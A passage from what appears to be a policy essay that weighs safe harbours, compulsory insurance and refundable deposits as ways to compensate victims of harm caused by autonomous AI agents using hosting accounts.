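Such a safe harbour is valuable only to a provider that would otherwise be liable. US hosts face so little liability for harm to strangers that most wouldn't pay for an audit to escape it, so Congress would have to create a duty along with the protection. Congress would also have to measure results, because banks have spent enormous sums on procedures without anyone knowing how much crime those procedures prevent.

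### Compulsory insurance and deposits

Insurance would pay victims even if no provider had been careless. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* describes ETHOS, a proposal that combines a global registry of agents with legal entities that must carry insurance. Blycha and colleagues warn that if the companies behind agents are strictly liable but there are no reliable records of which agent did what, nobody can manage or insure the risk, and companies may decide not to use agents at all.

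With the illustrative figures above, $20 million of damage spread over 1,000,000 accounts comes to $20 per account, before the insurer's own costs. That would be acceptable for a business but heavy for someone with a $5 server. Insurers usually refuse to pay for harm the insured caused on purpose, so compulsory insurance would have to make them pay the victim anyway and let them recover the money from the operator if they could, as many countries do for car accidents.

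A deposit is simpler, because the agent can pay it from a wallet and nobody has to know who operates it. It would compensate victims poorly, since $500 is only 0.25% of $200,000. But it would make it expensive to lose accounts. An agent that wanted ten servers would have to tie up $5,000 and would lose $500 each time a host closed an account for abuse. The host shouldn't keep that money, because it would then profit from every mistaken suspension.
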